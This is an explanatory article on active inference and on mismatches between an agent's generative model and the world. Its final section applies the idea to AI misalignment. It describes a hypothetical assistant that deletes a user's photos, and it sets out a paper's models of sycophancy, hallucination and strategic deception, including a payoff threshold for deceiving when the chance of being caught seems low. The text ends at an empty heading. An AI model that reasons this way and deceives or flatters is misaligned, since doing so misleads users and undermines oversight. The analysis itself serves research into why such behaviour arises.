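# Generative model and generative process in active inference, and what their mismatch means for AI

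## The agent's model and the process that produces its observations

Active inference is a theory of how living and artificial agents perceive, learn and act. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it from the free energy principle, a more general account of how self-organising systems persist. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of how its sensations arise, uses this model to infer what is going on around it, and acts to bring about the sensations it prefers. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists applications ranging from navigation and reading to hallucinations and the video game Doom.

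In active inference, the generative process is whatever in the world produces the agent's observations and responds to its actions. The generative model is the agent's own joint probability distribution over those observations and their hidden causes. Friston, Parr and de Vries (2017) stress this distinction in *The graphical brain* because active inference studies how the two affect each other. The process supplies observations, the agent uses its model to turn them into beliefs, and its resulting actions alter the process. Friston had already pointed out in 2009 that the equations for the two may differ. An agent can therefore reason correctly from its model and still be wrong about the world. The same is true of an AI system that plans with a world model, a broader term for a system's internal account of how its environment behaves.

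Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, notes that authors in this literature use "belief" interchangeably with "probability distribution", so an agent can have beliefs without being aware of anything.

### Two decision processes with a shared interface

In the discrete-time version of the theory, the generative process and the generative model are both partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, a hidden state changes from step to step, partly in response to actions, and the agent sees only observations that depend on that state. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) defines the generative process by its finite sets of states, observations and actions, and by two functions. The transition function takes a state and an action and returns the probabilities of the next state. The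 emission function takes a state and returns the probability of each observation. The process has no reward function, because active inference places goals in the agent.

The generative model is a joint distribution with the same general structure:

P(o, s, π, A, B) = P(π) P(A) P(B) P(s₁) · ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, π, B) · ∏ P(oₜ | sₜ, A)

Here π is a policy, or sequence of actions. Each column of the matrix A holds the agent's probabilities for the observations in one hidden state, so A is the agent's version of the emission function. B holds the agent's probabilities for transitions between hidden states, with one matrix per action. The agent need not start with the right probabilities. It can hold a Dirichlet distribution over each column, a distribution over probabilities with parameters that work like counts. As Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues explain in *Active inference and learning* (2016),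 the counts record how often the agent has met each combination of state and outcome, and they determine both the estimated probability and the agent's confidence in it.

The process and the model share their actions and observations, since the agent's sensors and effectors connect the two, but everything else may differ. The probabilities in A and B may be inaccurate, and so may the list of hidden states. Da Costa and colleagues write that these states "may or may not exist in the external world". A delivery robot's model might give a corridor two states, clear and blocked, while the real corridor contains people, doors and trolleys in many arrangements. Researchers disagree about whether a good model must still copy the world's structure.

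Friston and colleagues also assign actions to the process and policies to the model. An agent has beliefs about what it will do, and the movements its muscles or motors then make are events in the world. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares the more usual variant with one in which the agent has no direct record of its past actions and must infer them from its observations.

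### Surprise and variational free energy

The surprise of an observation o, measured in nats, is −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability the model assigns to o, summed over all hidden states. An observation with probability 0.5 under the model has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats.

In any model of realistic size the sum over hidden states is too large to compute, and so is the exact posterior P(s|o), the belief about the state that Bayes' rule would give. The agent instead keeps an approximate belief Q(s) and computes the variational free energy:

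F = E_Q[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)] = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

The first expression needs only the joint distribution, which the agent has. The second follows from writing P(o, s) as P(s|o) P(o) and taking ln P(o) out of the average, since it does not depend on s. KL divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. Da Costa and colleagues point out that F equals the surprise only when Q is the exact posterior, and that otherwise an agent generally cannot know how far F exceeds the surprise. Machine-learning researchers use the same quantity with its sign reversed, called the evidence lower bound, as the training objective for the neural networks described in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019).

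An agent can lower F by changing its beliefs to fit its sensory data or by acting to change the data (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025, *Five Fristonian Formulae*). The posterior in the formula, however, is the one that the agent's own model implies. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) shows formally that minimising F over Q brings the belief close to the model's posterior but does not determine how that posterior relates to the environment. According to the paper, a model that is wrong in some meaningful way will keep free energy too high, and the agent must then select or build a better one. That is often right, but it depends on the error affecting the observations.

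### Preferences and expected free energy

Active inference represents an agent's goals as prior preferences, which are outcomes the agent expects to observe. Da Costa and colleagues treat them as an optimism bias inside the generative model. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* lists the preference distribution as a component separate from the model. The choice is mostly a matter of convention, but it affects what counts as a mismatch. If preferences are part of the generative model, a hungry animal's model differs from the generative process just because the animal has not yet eaten, even though this difference is not an error.

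Variational free energy requires an observation, so it cannot score a plan whose observations lie in the future. For that purpose the agent uses expected free energy. With C(o) for the preferred distribution over outcomes, the score of a policy π at one future step is

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ C(o)] + E_Q(s|π) H[P(o|s)]

The first term, risk, measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan are from those it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is the average entropy (uncertainty, in nats) of observations once the state is known. It is high, for example, for a plan that takes the agent into fog. The agent favours plans with low G, usually giving each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G).

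Rearranging the same score gives the expected value of −ln C(o) minus the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) uses a version of this form. Both terms are in nats, so one nat of expected information gain always offsets one nat of expected −ln C(o), whereas other methods tune this exchange rate for each task.

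The definition of expected free energy, G, is not settled. Torresan and colleagues measure risk over states instead of outcomes, and Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, subtracts a further term, novelty, for what a plan would teach the agent about its own parameters. Kenny observes that the free energy principle does not specify a precise formula, and he derives action from a single KL criterion without using expected free energy. In each version, though, the agent computes the score from its own A, B and Q, not from the generative process, so a low score is only as reliable as the model's forecasts.

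### Free energy averaged over the true process

Let p*(o) be the probability with which the process actually produces o. Averaging F over p* gives the mean of −ln P(o) plus the mean inference error. Adding and subtracting ln p*(o) then splits the mean surprise in two:

average F = H[p*(o)] + KL[p*(o) ‖ P(o)] + average of KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)]

The entropy H[p*(o)] is the randomness of the observations. The second term is the gap between what the process produces and what the model predicts, and the third is the error of approximate inference. This identity is standard in machine learning. For example, *Latent Space Energy-Based Model of Symbol-Vector Coupling for Text Generation and Classification* (2021) trains a text model by minimising the second and third terms and treats the entropy of the data as a constant.

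Perfect inference removes the last term and leaves the other two unchanged. An agent with unlimited computing power and a bad model would still have the middle term on every observation, and could shrink it only by changing the model.

For an agent that acts, even the entropy is not constant, because its actions affect p*. A robot that turns its camera to a blank wall will lower its average free energy without improving its model of the room. The middle term compares distributions over observations, not hidden states, so it can be zero while the agent's beliefs about the hidden state are badly wrong.

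### Wrong values and misspecification

The middle term can be above zero for two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is that the agent has the right kind of model but the wrong parameter values. Some available setting of the parameters θ then brings KL[p*(o) ‖ P(o|θ)] to zero, and enough informative data will move the agent towards that setting, provided that its prior does not rule it out. The second is that no available setting brings the divergence to zero. This is misspecification, which *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) defines as the true distribution lying outside the family of distributions that the model can produce. A misspecified agent that keeps learning will tend towards the setting with the smallest divergence and stay there.

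In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) separate the same two sources of error in prediction problems. Misspecification bias is the squared gap between the truth and the best predictor in the model class, and no training data can change it. Estimation bias is the squared gap between that best predictor and the one the learner has reached, and it depends on the data. A third term accounts for the interaction between the two errors. When they point in opposite directions they partly cancel, so moving closer to the best predictor in the class does not always reduce the total error.

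### A sensor that is worse than the model assumes

Suppose a hidden state is either "safe" or "unsafe", with equal odds, and an agent reads it through a sensor. In the generative process, the sensor is right 70% of the time, but the agent's model fixes the sensor's accuracy at 90%. Errors are independent from one reading to the next, and the agent's inference is exact, so the third term of the decomposition is zero.

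Suppose the agent takes two readings of the same state and both are "safe". Using its assumed sensor accuracy of 0.9, Bayes' rule gives a belief in "safe" of 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.988. Using the actual accuracy of 0.7, the belief should be 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845. The agent is therefore wrong in about 1 in 6 such cases, although it expects to be wrong in about 1 in 82.

| Quantity | Agent's model (accuracy 0.9) | Process (accuracy 0.7) |
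|---|---|---|
| Belief in "safe" after one "safe" reading | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| Belief in "safe" after two "safe" readings | 0.988 | 0.845 |
| "Safe" readings, one reading per fresh state | 50% | 50% |
| Pairs of readings that agree | 82% | 58% |
| Ambiguity of a reading | 0.325 nats | 0.611 nats |
| Information expected from the first reading | 0.368 nats | 0.082 nats |
| Information expected from a third reading after two "safe" ones | 0.021 nats | 0.044 nats |

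The error also distorts the agent's planning. Cooper and Velasquez analyse a problem of this form, with two equally likely states and one imperfect sensor. The information expected from a first look is ln 2 minus the entropy that remains afterwards. Because the agent assumes the wrong sensor accuracy, it overestimates this information by a factor of about four and a half, which makes it too eager to look. After two matching readings, it underestimates the information from a third by half and so is likely to stop too soon.

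Experience would not reveal the fault if the agent takes one reading of each state and then moves on to a fresh one. The two states are equally likely, so a symmetric sensor of any accuracy reports "safe" half the time. The middle term of the decomposition is therefore exactly zero, and average free energy is ln 2, the lowest value that any model of these readings could reach, even though the agent's model is wrong about the sensor's accuracy, which it takes to be 0.9 instead of 0.7.

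Paired readings of the same state do carry a trace. The model predicts that the two will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and in the process they agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The divergence is

0.58 ln(0.58/0.82) + 0.42 ln(0.42/0.18) ≈ 0.155 nats per pair

Average free energy is therefore 1.528 nats per pair, where a model with the right accuracy would reach 1.373.

The agent can learn from this evidence only if its model treats accuracy as a parameter to be learned. If the model fixes accuracy at 0.9, the excess of 0.155 nats recurs with every pair for as long as the agent runs. The model is misspecified, and nothing in it can change to reduce the excess. If the agent instead treats accuracy as unknown, with 0.9 and 0.7 as the candidates, then after 50 pairs, of which 29 agree, the evidence favours 0.7 by about 2,300 to 1. An agent that began at 99 to 1 in favour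 of 0.9 would end at roughly 23 to 1 in favour of 0.7. In this case the model included the right accuracy, and the agent's only mistake was to favour the wrong value at first. If the agent allows every accuracy from 0 to 1, it also needs a prior belief that the sensor does better than chance, because a sensor that is right 30% of the time also produces 58% agreement.

Waldeck builds agents of this adaptable kind, with Dirichlet distributions over both the observation and the transition probabilities. Adjustable parameters help only if the agent gathers the observations needed to adjust them. In two grid worlds where only a planner that learns its model can find the safe route, the agent that also valued novelty when planning reached the goal in every episode. Planners that used the same learning rule but did not value novelty stopped improving or took risky routes.

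Making the accuracy learnable does not rule out misspecification either. Suppose the sensor is right 90% of the time when the state is safe and only 50% of the time when it is unsafe. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but 70% of its readings are now "safe", and a model with a single accuracy for both states predicts 50% "safe" readings whatever value it learns. The divergence cannot fall below 0.082 nats per reading unless the model has a separate accuracy for each state, as it would with a full A matrix.

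If the second reading instead repeats the first, errors included, the agent cannot detect the fault from its readings. Every pair agrees, so the agent, which still assumes independent errors, concludes that its sensor is perfect. It then predicts the paired readings exactly, but is certain of a state that it gets wrong 30% of the time.

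## When a model that differs from the world helps and when it harms

An agent's wrong belief about how it will move can be useful, because the agent may be able to make it true, whereas a wrong belief about a sensor can only mislead it. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) built two simulations on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*. They describe action as an attempt to conceal the discrepancy between the equations that generate an agent's data and those in its generative model.

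### A false prediction that works as a goal

In the first simulation, the agent models itself as moving along a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic path that loops through three dimensions without repeating exactly. In the generative process, however, the states decay to zero and stay there unless action or outside forces move them. The agent's sensations therefore differ from its predictions, and it can remove the error by revising its belief about its motion or by pushing itself along the predicted path.

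Precision, the inverse of variance, determines which of the two applies. The simulation used a log-precision of 16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of exp(−16/2), or about 0.0003. This is tiny compared with the motion the agent predicts, so the agent treats its false equations of motion as almost exact.

A one-variable case shows the effect. Suppose an agent predicts a velocity of 1 while its sensors report 0. With Gaussian errors, the belief with the lowest free energy is an average weighted by the precision of the prediction, Πₚ, and of the sensors, Πₛ:

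μ = (Πₚ · 1 + Πₛ · 0) / (Πₚ + Πₛ)

If the log-precisions are 16 for the prediction and 8 for the sensors, μ is 0.9997. The agent still believes it is moving, and nearly all of the gap between belief and sensation remains for it to close by acting. If the prediction's log-precision is only 4, μ drops to 0.018. The agent then believes it is at rest and has almost no gap to close.

In the simulation, action alone drove the agent around the attractor, and an outside force hardly changed its path. With action switched off, the same force left the agent wandering around zero.

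The second simulation used the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car must park on a hill too steep for its engine, so it first has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Friston and colleagues created a training environment with extra forces that carried the car to the parking place. The agent went through 16 trials there without acting and learned to expect this movement. The researchers then removed the extra forces and stopped all learning. The agent's model was now false, and in acting to fulfil it the agent backed up, climbed the hill and held the car in place. It also countered a simulated wind that it could not perceive. When the researchers lowered the precision of the learned expectations step by step, the car first rocked back and forth more than it needed to, then got stuck repeating a movement at the bottom, and finally stopped resisting gravity.

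The false model helped in both simulations because the researchers chose a prediction that was desirable and that the agent could fulfil. For the mountain car, they also tuned the training forces until they got the desired result, so they had solved much of the control problem before the agent learned anything. High precision also has a drawback: if the engine were too weak even with a run-up, an equally confident agent would keep believing in motion it could not produce.

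### Whether a good model must copy the world

The Lorenz agent's model is deliberately unlike its environment, but many researchers expect a successful agent's model to resemble the world. They often cite a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". "Model" here means roughly a coarse-grained copy that behaves as the system does. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that the original proof covers only regulators that are no more complex than necessary. They add that artificial-life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

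Virgo and colleagues prove a different result, for deterministic systems in discrete time. Their theorem concerns a set of acceptable states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. If the set has a part that the agent and its environment never leave once they start in it, an observer can consistently describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors change. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the agent. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a copy of the world inside every competent agent.

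A stronger claim, from the physics behind the free energy principle, is that a system's internal states track, or synchronise with, external ones. The claim depends on the system's Markov blanket, the set of sensory and active states through which it and its surroundings influence each other. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives a smooth map from the most likely internal state to the most likely external state, given the blanket state. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) presents the existence of this map as an assumption of the principle. The assumption is substantial, because no such map exists if two blanket states go with the same most likely internal state but different most likely external states.

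Torresan and colleagues use "synchronization" differently, to describe intuitively how an active inference agent aims to bring its generative model into line with the generative process, so that A and B come to approximate the true emission and transition functions. Tracking a state does not require this. A thermometer, for example, tracks a room's temperature without a model of the heating.

In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) distinguish an organism's current belief from its generative model. The organism's internal states encode the belief, Q, about what is causing its sensations, and it is this belief, rather than the model, that synchronises with the surroundings. They argue that the generative model is implicit in how the organism behaves and works as a control system, rather than encoded in the brain. The model sets out what ought to happen to a creature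 of that kind, and the creature then brings it about in "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy". They therefore deny that generative models are structural representations, meaning internal structures that guide action by resembling what they stand for, as a map does.

Their argument fits movement well, since nothing in the world corresponds to a hand gesture until someone makes it. It fits engineered agents less well, because a program that stores A and B as arrays physically encodes its generative model, and a programmer can check those arrays against the environment. Ramstead and colleagues do accept, however, that internal states carry exploitable structural similarities to the world.

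*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* compares the process and the model by their behaviour instead of their structure. It treats both as POMDPs and uses coalgebra, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by what they output over time. The paper considers three definitions of equivalence. One matches individual hidden states and requires matching states to give the same observation probabilities, which the paper finds too strict. Another compares only how Bayesian beliefs change and ignores observations, which is far too loose because it makes all such systems equivalent.

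The paper's preferred definition compares probability distributions over hidden states. A distribution in the model is equivalent to one in the process if both give the same probabilities for the next observation, and if the distributions that follow any given action are again equivalent. For example, the process for a fair coin might have a single state that yields heads half the time, while the model has two states, "will land heads" and "will land tails", one of which is chosen at random before each toss. Neither state in the model matches the state in the process, but a 50/50 distribution over the two gives the same probabilities for every toss. A model can also meet this definition while being much simpler than the world. The two-state corridor model does so provided that all the real arrangements that count as "blocked" look alike to the robot's sensors and clear at the same rate.

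The definition misses some errors because it carries the distributions forward without updating them on what the agent sees. The agent that overrates its 70% sensor would satisfy it, since the agent's model and the process both give "safe" a probability of one half at every step. The agent's error shows only in how often two readings of the same state agree. To catch this error, the definition would have to compare the probabilities of whole sequences of observations.

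The 2025 result also covers only perception, leaving learning, action and the choice of policies to later work. This matters because the definition requires agreement after every possible action, but an agent that learns while pursuing a goal mostly sees the results of the actions it favours.

### Models learned for action

*Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) simulates a bacterium that learns an action-oriented model, which keeps only what matters for the agent's behaviour and may misrepresent the rest. The bacterium performs chemotaxis, moving up a chemical gradient, by either running forward or tumbling, which turns it in a random direction. In the generative process, it has a continuous position and orientation relative to a chemical source. Its generative model has only two hidden states, a positive gradient (facing the source)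 and a negative one, which it observes without error. It prefers positive gradients and, starting from random beliefs, has to learn how running and tumbling change the gradient.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing actions during learning: to reach preferred outcomes, to gain information about the model's parameters, to do both through expected free energy, or at random. They trained 300 models for each combination of strategy and learning time. To test a model, they placed an agent 400 units from the source and let it act for 1,000 steps without further learning. Every agent used expected free energy during the test, so any difference in performance came from the learned models.

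| Strategy during learning | Accuracy of the whole model | Agents showing no chemotaxis after 4,000 learning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcomes only | Lowest | 36% |
| Information only | Highest, level with random | None |
| Random | Highest, level with information only | None |
| Expected free energy | In between | None |

Agents that used expected free energy needed the fewest learning steps to reach the source reliably, although their models were less accurate overall than those of the random and information-seeking agents. The expected free energy agents spent most of their time running up the gradient and learned most about doing so. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed their preferences, these agents instead learned most about running down the gradient.

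Accuracy also depended on who chose the actions. The agents that pursued only preferred outcomes had the least accurate models overall, but they made the smallest errors when predicting the results of their own choices. A test that used only those predictions would have ranked their models as the most accurate.

Tschantz and colleagues conclude that their agents behaved adaptively "because of" their models' departures from the truth, not just in spite of them. This is convincing for the preferences, because the agent's model assigns a high probability to positive gradients before there is any reason to expect them, and this false expectation drives the behaviour, as it does in the Lorenz agent. It is less convincing for the neglected transitions. Leaving them unlearned saved time, but a model that was equally good at running uphill and also accurate elsewhere should have steered at least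 as well. The gaps could also become harmful if the agent's goals changed, and the researchers acknowledge that a new task requiring different patterns of movement might favour a more complete model.

### The bad bootstrap

The 36% of agents that failed had fallen into what Tschantz and colleagues call a bad bootstrap, in which a poor model leads the agent to take actions that keep the model poor. Extending training to 10,000 steps did not change the results. One failed model, chosen at random for inspection, contained the false belief that an agent facing the source is more likely to stay in a positive gradient by tumbling than by running.

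An example with invented numbers shows how an agent can get stuck with a false belief. Suppose that running in a positive gradient nearly always preserves it, but the agent's random starting beliefs put the chance at 30%. Tumbling preserves it about half the time, and the agent starts with an estimate of 40%. The agent wants a positive gradient, so it tumbles. As it gathers data about tumbling, that estimate rises towards the correct 50%. The estimate for running stays at 30% because the agent never runs, so the gap between the two estimates widens and the agent has even less reason to try running.

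By this stage the agent predicts the results of the actions it takes well. Its only error is in its beliefs about an action it does not take, so its observations never provide evidence against those beliefs.

Information-seeking breaks the loop. Tschantz and colleagues gave a faulty model of this kind to an agent that used expected free energy. The agent tumbled for about 900 steps, and as it did so, it expected to learn less from another tumble. It still expected to learn as much from running as before, because it had learned nothing new about running. Eventually running scored better overall, so the agent tried it, found that it preserved positive gradients, and from then on ran to get that outcome. It never finished learning about tumbling because it no longer needed to.

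This is good evidence that some exploration is necessary, but weaker evidence for expected free energy in particular. Random actions also prevented every failure, as one would expect with only two actions and two modelled states. In a larger state space, seeking information produced considerably more accurate models than acting at random. The researchers also divided the value of preferred outcomes by ten to keep it in the same range as the value of information, so the balance between the two did not follow from the theory alone. Tschantz and colleagues expect bad bootstraps wherever a learner's parameters determine the data it learns from. Language models trained on their own outputs can also meet this condition.

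### Sound inference from a bad model

An agent caught in a bad bootstrap may be applying Bayes' rule correctly at every step. In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) base an approach to psychiatry on this idea. They ask whether a person's behaviour is optimal given that person's own generative model, whereas researchers usually judge it against the true structure of the task. On this view, a patient's inference may work properly but start from faulty prior beliefs.

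One example is a gambling task. A player holds a small offer of 9 to 35 pence and can accept it or wait for a large offer of 80 pence. On each trial, the small offer may disappear, turn into the large one or carry over to the next trial. A game lasts four or eight trials. As the player waits, a loss becomes more likely and the large offer becomes less likely.

In a simplified version with one more trial to come, the player holds a small offer of 20 pence, and a large offer of 80 pence has a 10% chance of appearing. If the player thinks the small offer has a 20% chance of disappearing, waiting is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 22 pence, and the player should wait. If the player puts that chance at 40%, an equally sound calculation gives 18 pence, and the player should accept the small offer.

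Schwartenbeck and colleagues varied two prior beliefs of simulated players and ran 256 games at each of several settings. One was the hazard rate, the expected chance of losing the small offer. The other was the precision of beliefs about policies, which here means the player's confidence that a chosen plan will succeed. Players with low precision behaved more erratically and tended to accept too early. Players who expected a high hazard rate also accepted early, but their timing varied less. Players who expected a low hazard rate held out too long. The researchers propose that addiction combines low precision, which would explain impulsiveness, with a low expected hazard rate, which would explain risk-taking. Early acceptance in obsessive-compulsive disorder might instead come from expecting a high hazard rate.

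These distinctions are useful because the same symptom would call for different treatment depending on its cause. However, the addiction results are simulations that illustrate a hypothesis and include no patient data. An earlier brain-imaging experiment by the group does support part of the model. Participants with higher estimated precision waited longer, and activity in dopamine-producing regions of the midbrain followed the model's updates of precision.

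### What the complete class theorem allows

Schwartenbeck and colleagues cite complete class theorems to justify looking for the fault in a person's priors. They say these theorems suggest that any behaviour a loss function can describe is Bayes optimal under some prior beliefs. The theorems are narrower than that and concern only admissible decision rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the basic case, in which every admissible rule is optimal for some prior if there are finitely many possible states and losses are finite. The result fails for some problems with continuous parameters unless further conditions hold.

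If the loss function is fixed, the theorem leaves some behaviour unexplained. Suppose a player refuses 35 pence on the final trial, when nothing can follow. If more money is always better, no belief about the hazard rate makes this refusal optimal. But a researcher who can also change the loss function can explain even this refusal, for example by supposing that the player dislikes accepting small sums.

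Adjusting both at once also makes the explanation ambiguous. *What is value*, an earlier paper on active inference, acknowledges that the pair of prior and cost function behind a decision rule need not be unique. In the simplified game, a single decision to accept the 20 pence fits two explanations. The player may put the chance of losing it at 40%, or may put the chance at 20% but value the large offer as if it were only 50 pence, which makes waiting worth 19 pence.

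Saying that someone's behaviour is Bayes optimal under some prior therefore rules out very little. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, which also uses active inference, concedes that one can find priors and a utility function to account for any behaviour. But it says some behaviour still comes from broken inference, and suggests drug-induced psychosis and dementia as examples. The theorem cannot settle such cases, because it concerns which decisions follow which observations, not how a brain or a program arrives at them. The same limit applies to *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, which uses the theorem to treat a class of cost-minimising neural networks as implicitly performing active inference. If every network in the class does so, the informative question is which generative model a particular network has.

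Fitting models to individuals provides a partial answer. A model with three adjustable parameters cannot reproduce every pattern of choices, and parameters estimated from some of a person's games can fail to predict the rest. Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016), in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, describe a procedure that estimates each person's priors from their choices, looks for differences between groups, and checks whether the estimates predict which group a new person belongs to. Their worked example uses simulated data, so it shows that the method can recover priors when people reason as the model assumes, but it does not test whether they do. They write that, under active inference, prior beliefs are the only things one can infer about a subject, which rules out faulty inference as an explanation from the start.

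Choices alone may not reveal whether someone has a wrong model or draws wrong inferences from a correct one. For example, two people might read the 70% sensor. One wrongly believes that it is right 90% of the time and applies Bayes' rule correctly. The other knows the true accuracy but overreacts, changing the log odds by 2.6 times the proper amount after each reading. If both start from even odds, they reach practically the same confidence after any series of readings and make the same decisions. A different question, such as how often two readings should agree, would distinguish them. The first would say 82% and the second 58%. Researchers can separate a bad model from bad inference by fitting only if they include both among the candidates and collect data for which the two make different predictions.

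The estimates must also be stable enough to describe a person. Limongi, Skelton and colleagues (2024) report in *Increasing the Construct Validity of Computational Phenotypes of Mental Illness* that computational phenotypes, the profiles such fitting produces, still lack sufficient test–retest reliability.

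## Misalignment as a fault in an AI system's world model

Researchers who look for the beliefs behind a patient's choices can do the same for an AI system that misbehaves. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a user's old photographs to free disk space, and the user is upset. The assistant may have wrongly believed that a backup existed. It may have been right about the backup but wrongly believed that the user no longer wanted the photographs. Or it may have been right on both points and deleted the photographs anyway because it prefers an empty disk.

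The term "wrong model" could describe three different faults in these cases: a false belief about the world, a false belief about what the user wants, and an unwanted preference. Evidence about the backup would correct the first, and asking the user would correct the second. No evidence would correct the preference, because wanting an empty disk is not a claim that could be false. Better information could make matters worse, because an assistant with an accurate model is more likely to empty the disk.

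### Why active inference makes preferences look like beliefs

Active inference represents both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes an agent that chooses what to do by supposing it has achieved its goals, treating that success as an observation, and inferring which actions it most probably took. If the assistant's model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the disk being empty tomorrow, the number does not show whether this is a forecast or a goal.

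When the disk turns out to be full, an agent revises a forecast but keeps a preference and acts on the disk instead. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, interviewed by Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, explains that active inference keeps preferences unchanged with "fixed priors". For example, a person who gets cold still expects a normal body temperature, so they have to warm up. A fixed belief is a preference only if it also drives the agent to make it true. The agent whose model fixed its sensor's accuracy at 90% never revised that figure either, but the figure was an error.

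Kulveit adds that a brain working this way should be prone to wishful thinking, because it has trouble separating what it hopes for from what it expects. In an AI system with the same weakness, an unwanted preference could produce false beliefs about the world, and correcting those beliefs one at a time would not remove the preference that caused them.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that the theory separates an agent's beliefs, which are its posteriors, from its desires, which are its prior preferences. They trace unexpected behaviour to misspecified beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect model assumptions. Tracing the cause this way works when a program stores its preferences separately and a researcher can read them. It is much harder from behaviour alone, because many combinations of belief and preference can produce the same action.

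### False beliefs that experience does not correct

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) attributes several kinds of misalignment to false beliefs about the world. Its theory comes from economics, not active inference, and keeps utility separate from belief, so an unwanted preference cannot count as a false belief.

The economic idea is Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2014) introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each player acts optimally given the belief that best fits the data, measured by KL divergence, among those the player's model allows. The player's actions affect the data, and therefore which belief fits best.

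One example is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the next one. The two performances are independent, so a worse one usually follows a very good one, whatever the instructor does. Her model leaves this out, so she attributes the average change to her praise or criticism. If she praises every above-average performance and criticises the rest, results fall by 0.8 standard deviations on average after praise and rise by 0.8 after criticism. She concludes that criticism works and begins to criticise some good performances too, which changes her data and her estimates again. Suppose that unfair criticism damages her reputation by 1.8 times the performance's distance from the average. She then settles on criticising everything less than one standard deviation above average, or 84% of performances, although the best policy is to criticise half.

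An agent in a bad bootstrap lacks data about the action it avoids, but the instructor has plenty of data about both of her actions. She stays wrong because no setting of her model makes the second performance independent of the first.

For learners that never settle on one action, *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (2025) defines the largest self-justified set of actions. Each action in the set is optimal under some belief that best fits the results of actions in the set. Esponda and Pouzo show that every action a learner keeps returning to belongs to this set, though the set may also contain actions that the learner doesn't keep returning to.

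Xu and colleagues apply this loop to AI. The true process responds to the system's actions. The system adopts the available model that best fits those responses, weighting each action by how often it takes that action. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model, and that action produces the next response.

### The sycophancy trap

In their main case, a user states something false and the system either agrees or corrects the user. The true chance of approval is p_S for agreeing and p_H for correcting. The system's model has a single parameter, θ, which is the chance of approval for agreeing, and it assumes that the chance for correcting is 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a user who likes both responses or neither. If the system agrees in a fraction π_S of cases, the best-fitting value is

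θ* = π_S p_S + (1 − π_S)(1 − p_H)

and the system agrees whenever θ* is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of 90% of corrections and 60% of agreements. A system that knew both rates would always correct. A system that always agrees learns θ* = 0.6, infers that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. If it corrects in one case out of ten, users approve of 90% of those corrections, but θ* is still 0.55, so it still favours agreeing. It has to correct more than 20% of the time before the best-fitting model predicts more approval for correcting than for agreeing.

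| Approval rates | System that knows both rates | System with the one-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting above 50%, agreeing below | Corrects | Corrects |
| Agreeing above 50%, correcting below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Both above 50% | Chooses the higher | Either habit sustains itself |
| Both below 50% | Chooses the higher | Keeps switching |

Rewarding honesty more than flattery is therefore not enough to rule out sycophancy in this system. Only the conditions in the first row do that. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a truthful answer.

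The trap depends heavily on the single parameter. A system that kept a separate estimate for each action and occasionally tried both would escape it. Xu and colleagues present their model as a simple representative of many possible misspecifications, but they do not show that training leaves a language model with this limitation.

The account of strategic deception uses a different restriction, which confines the system's estimate of its chance of being caught to a fixed range. Honesty earns 10 points, while deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it is caught. Deception is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45. If the range is 0 to 0.1, a system that is caught nine times out of ten will still estimate the chance at 0.1 and expect 80 points from deceiving, when the true average is −80. If the whole range is above 0.45, the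 system is always honest.

If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, both actions are rationalizable, even when the true chance is higher than 0.45. An honest system gets no evidence about the risk, so it could hold an optimistic belief and try deceiving. But a system that remembered all its attempts would learn that deception is not worth the risk and stop, so deception can be rationalizable here without becoming a lasting habit.

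### Two experiments on six model families

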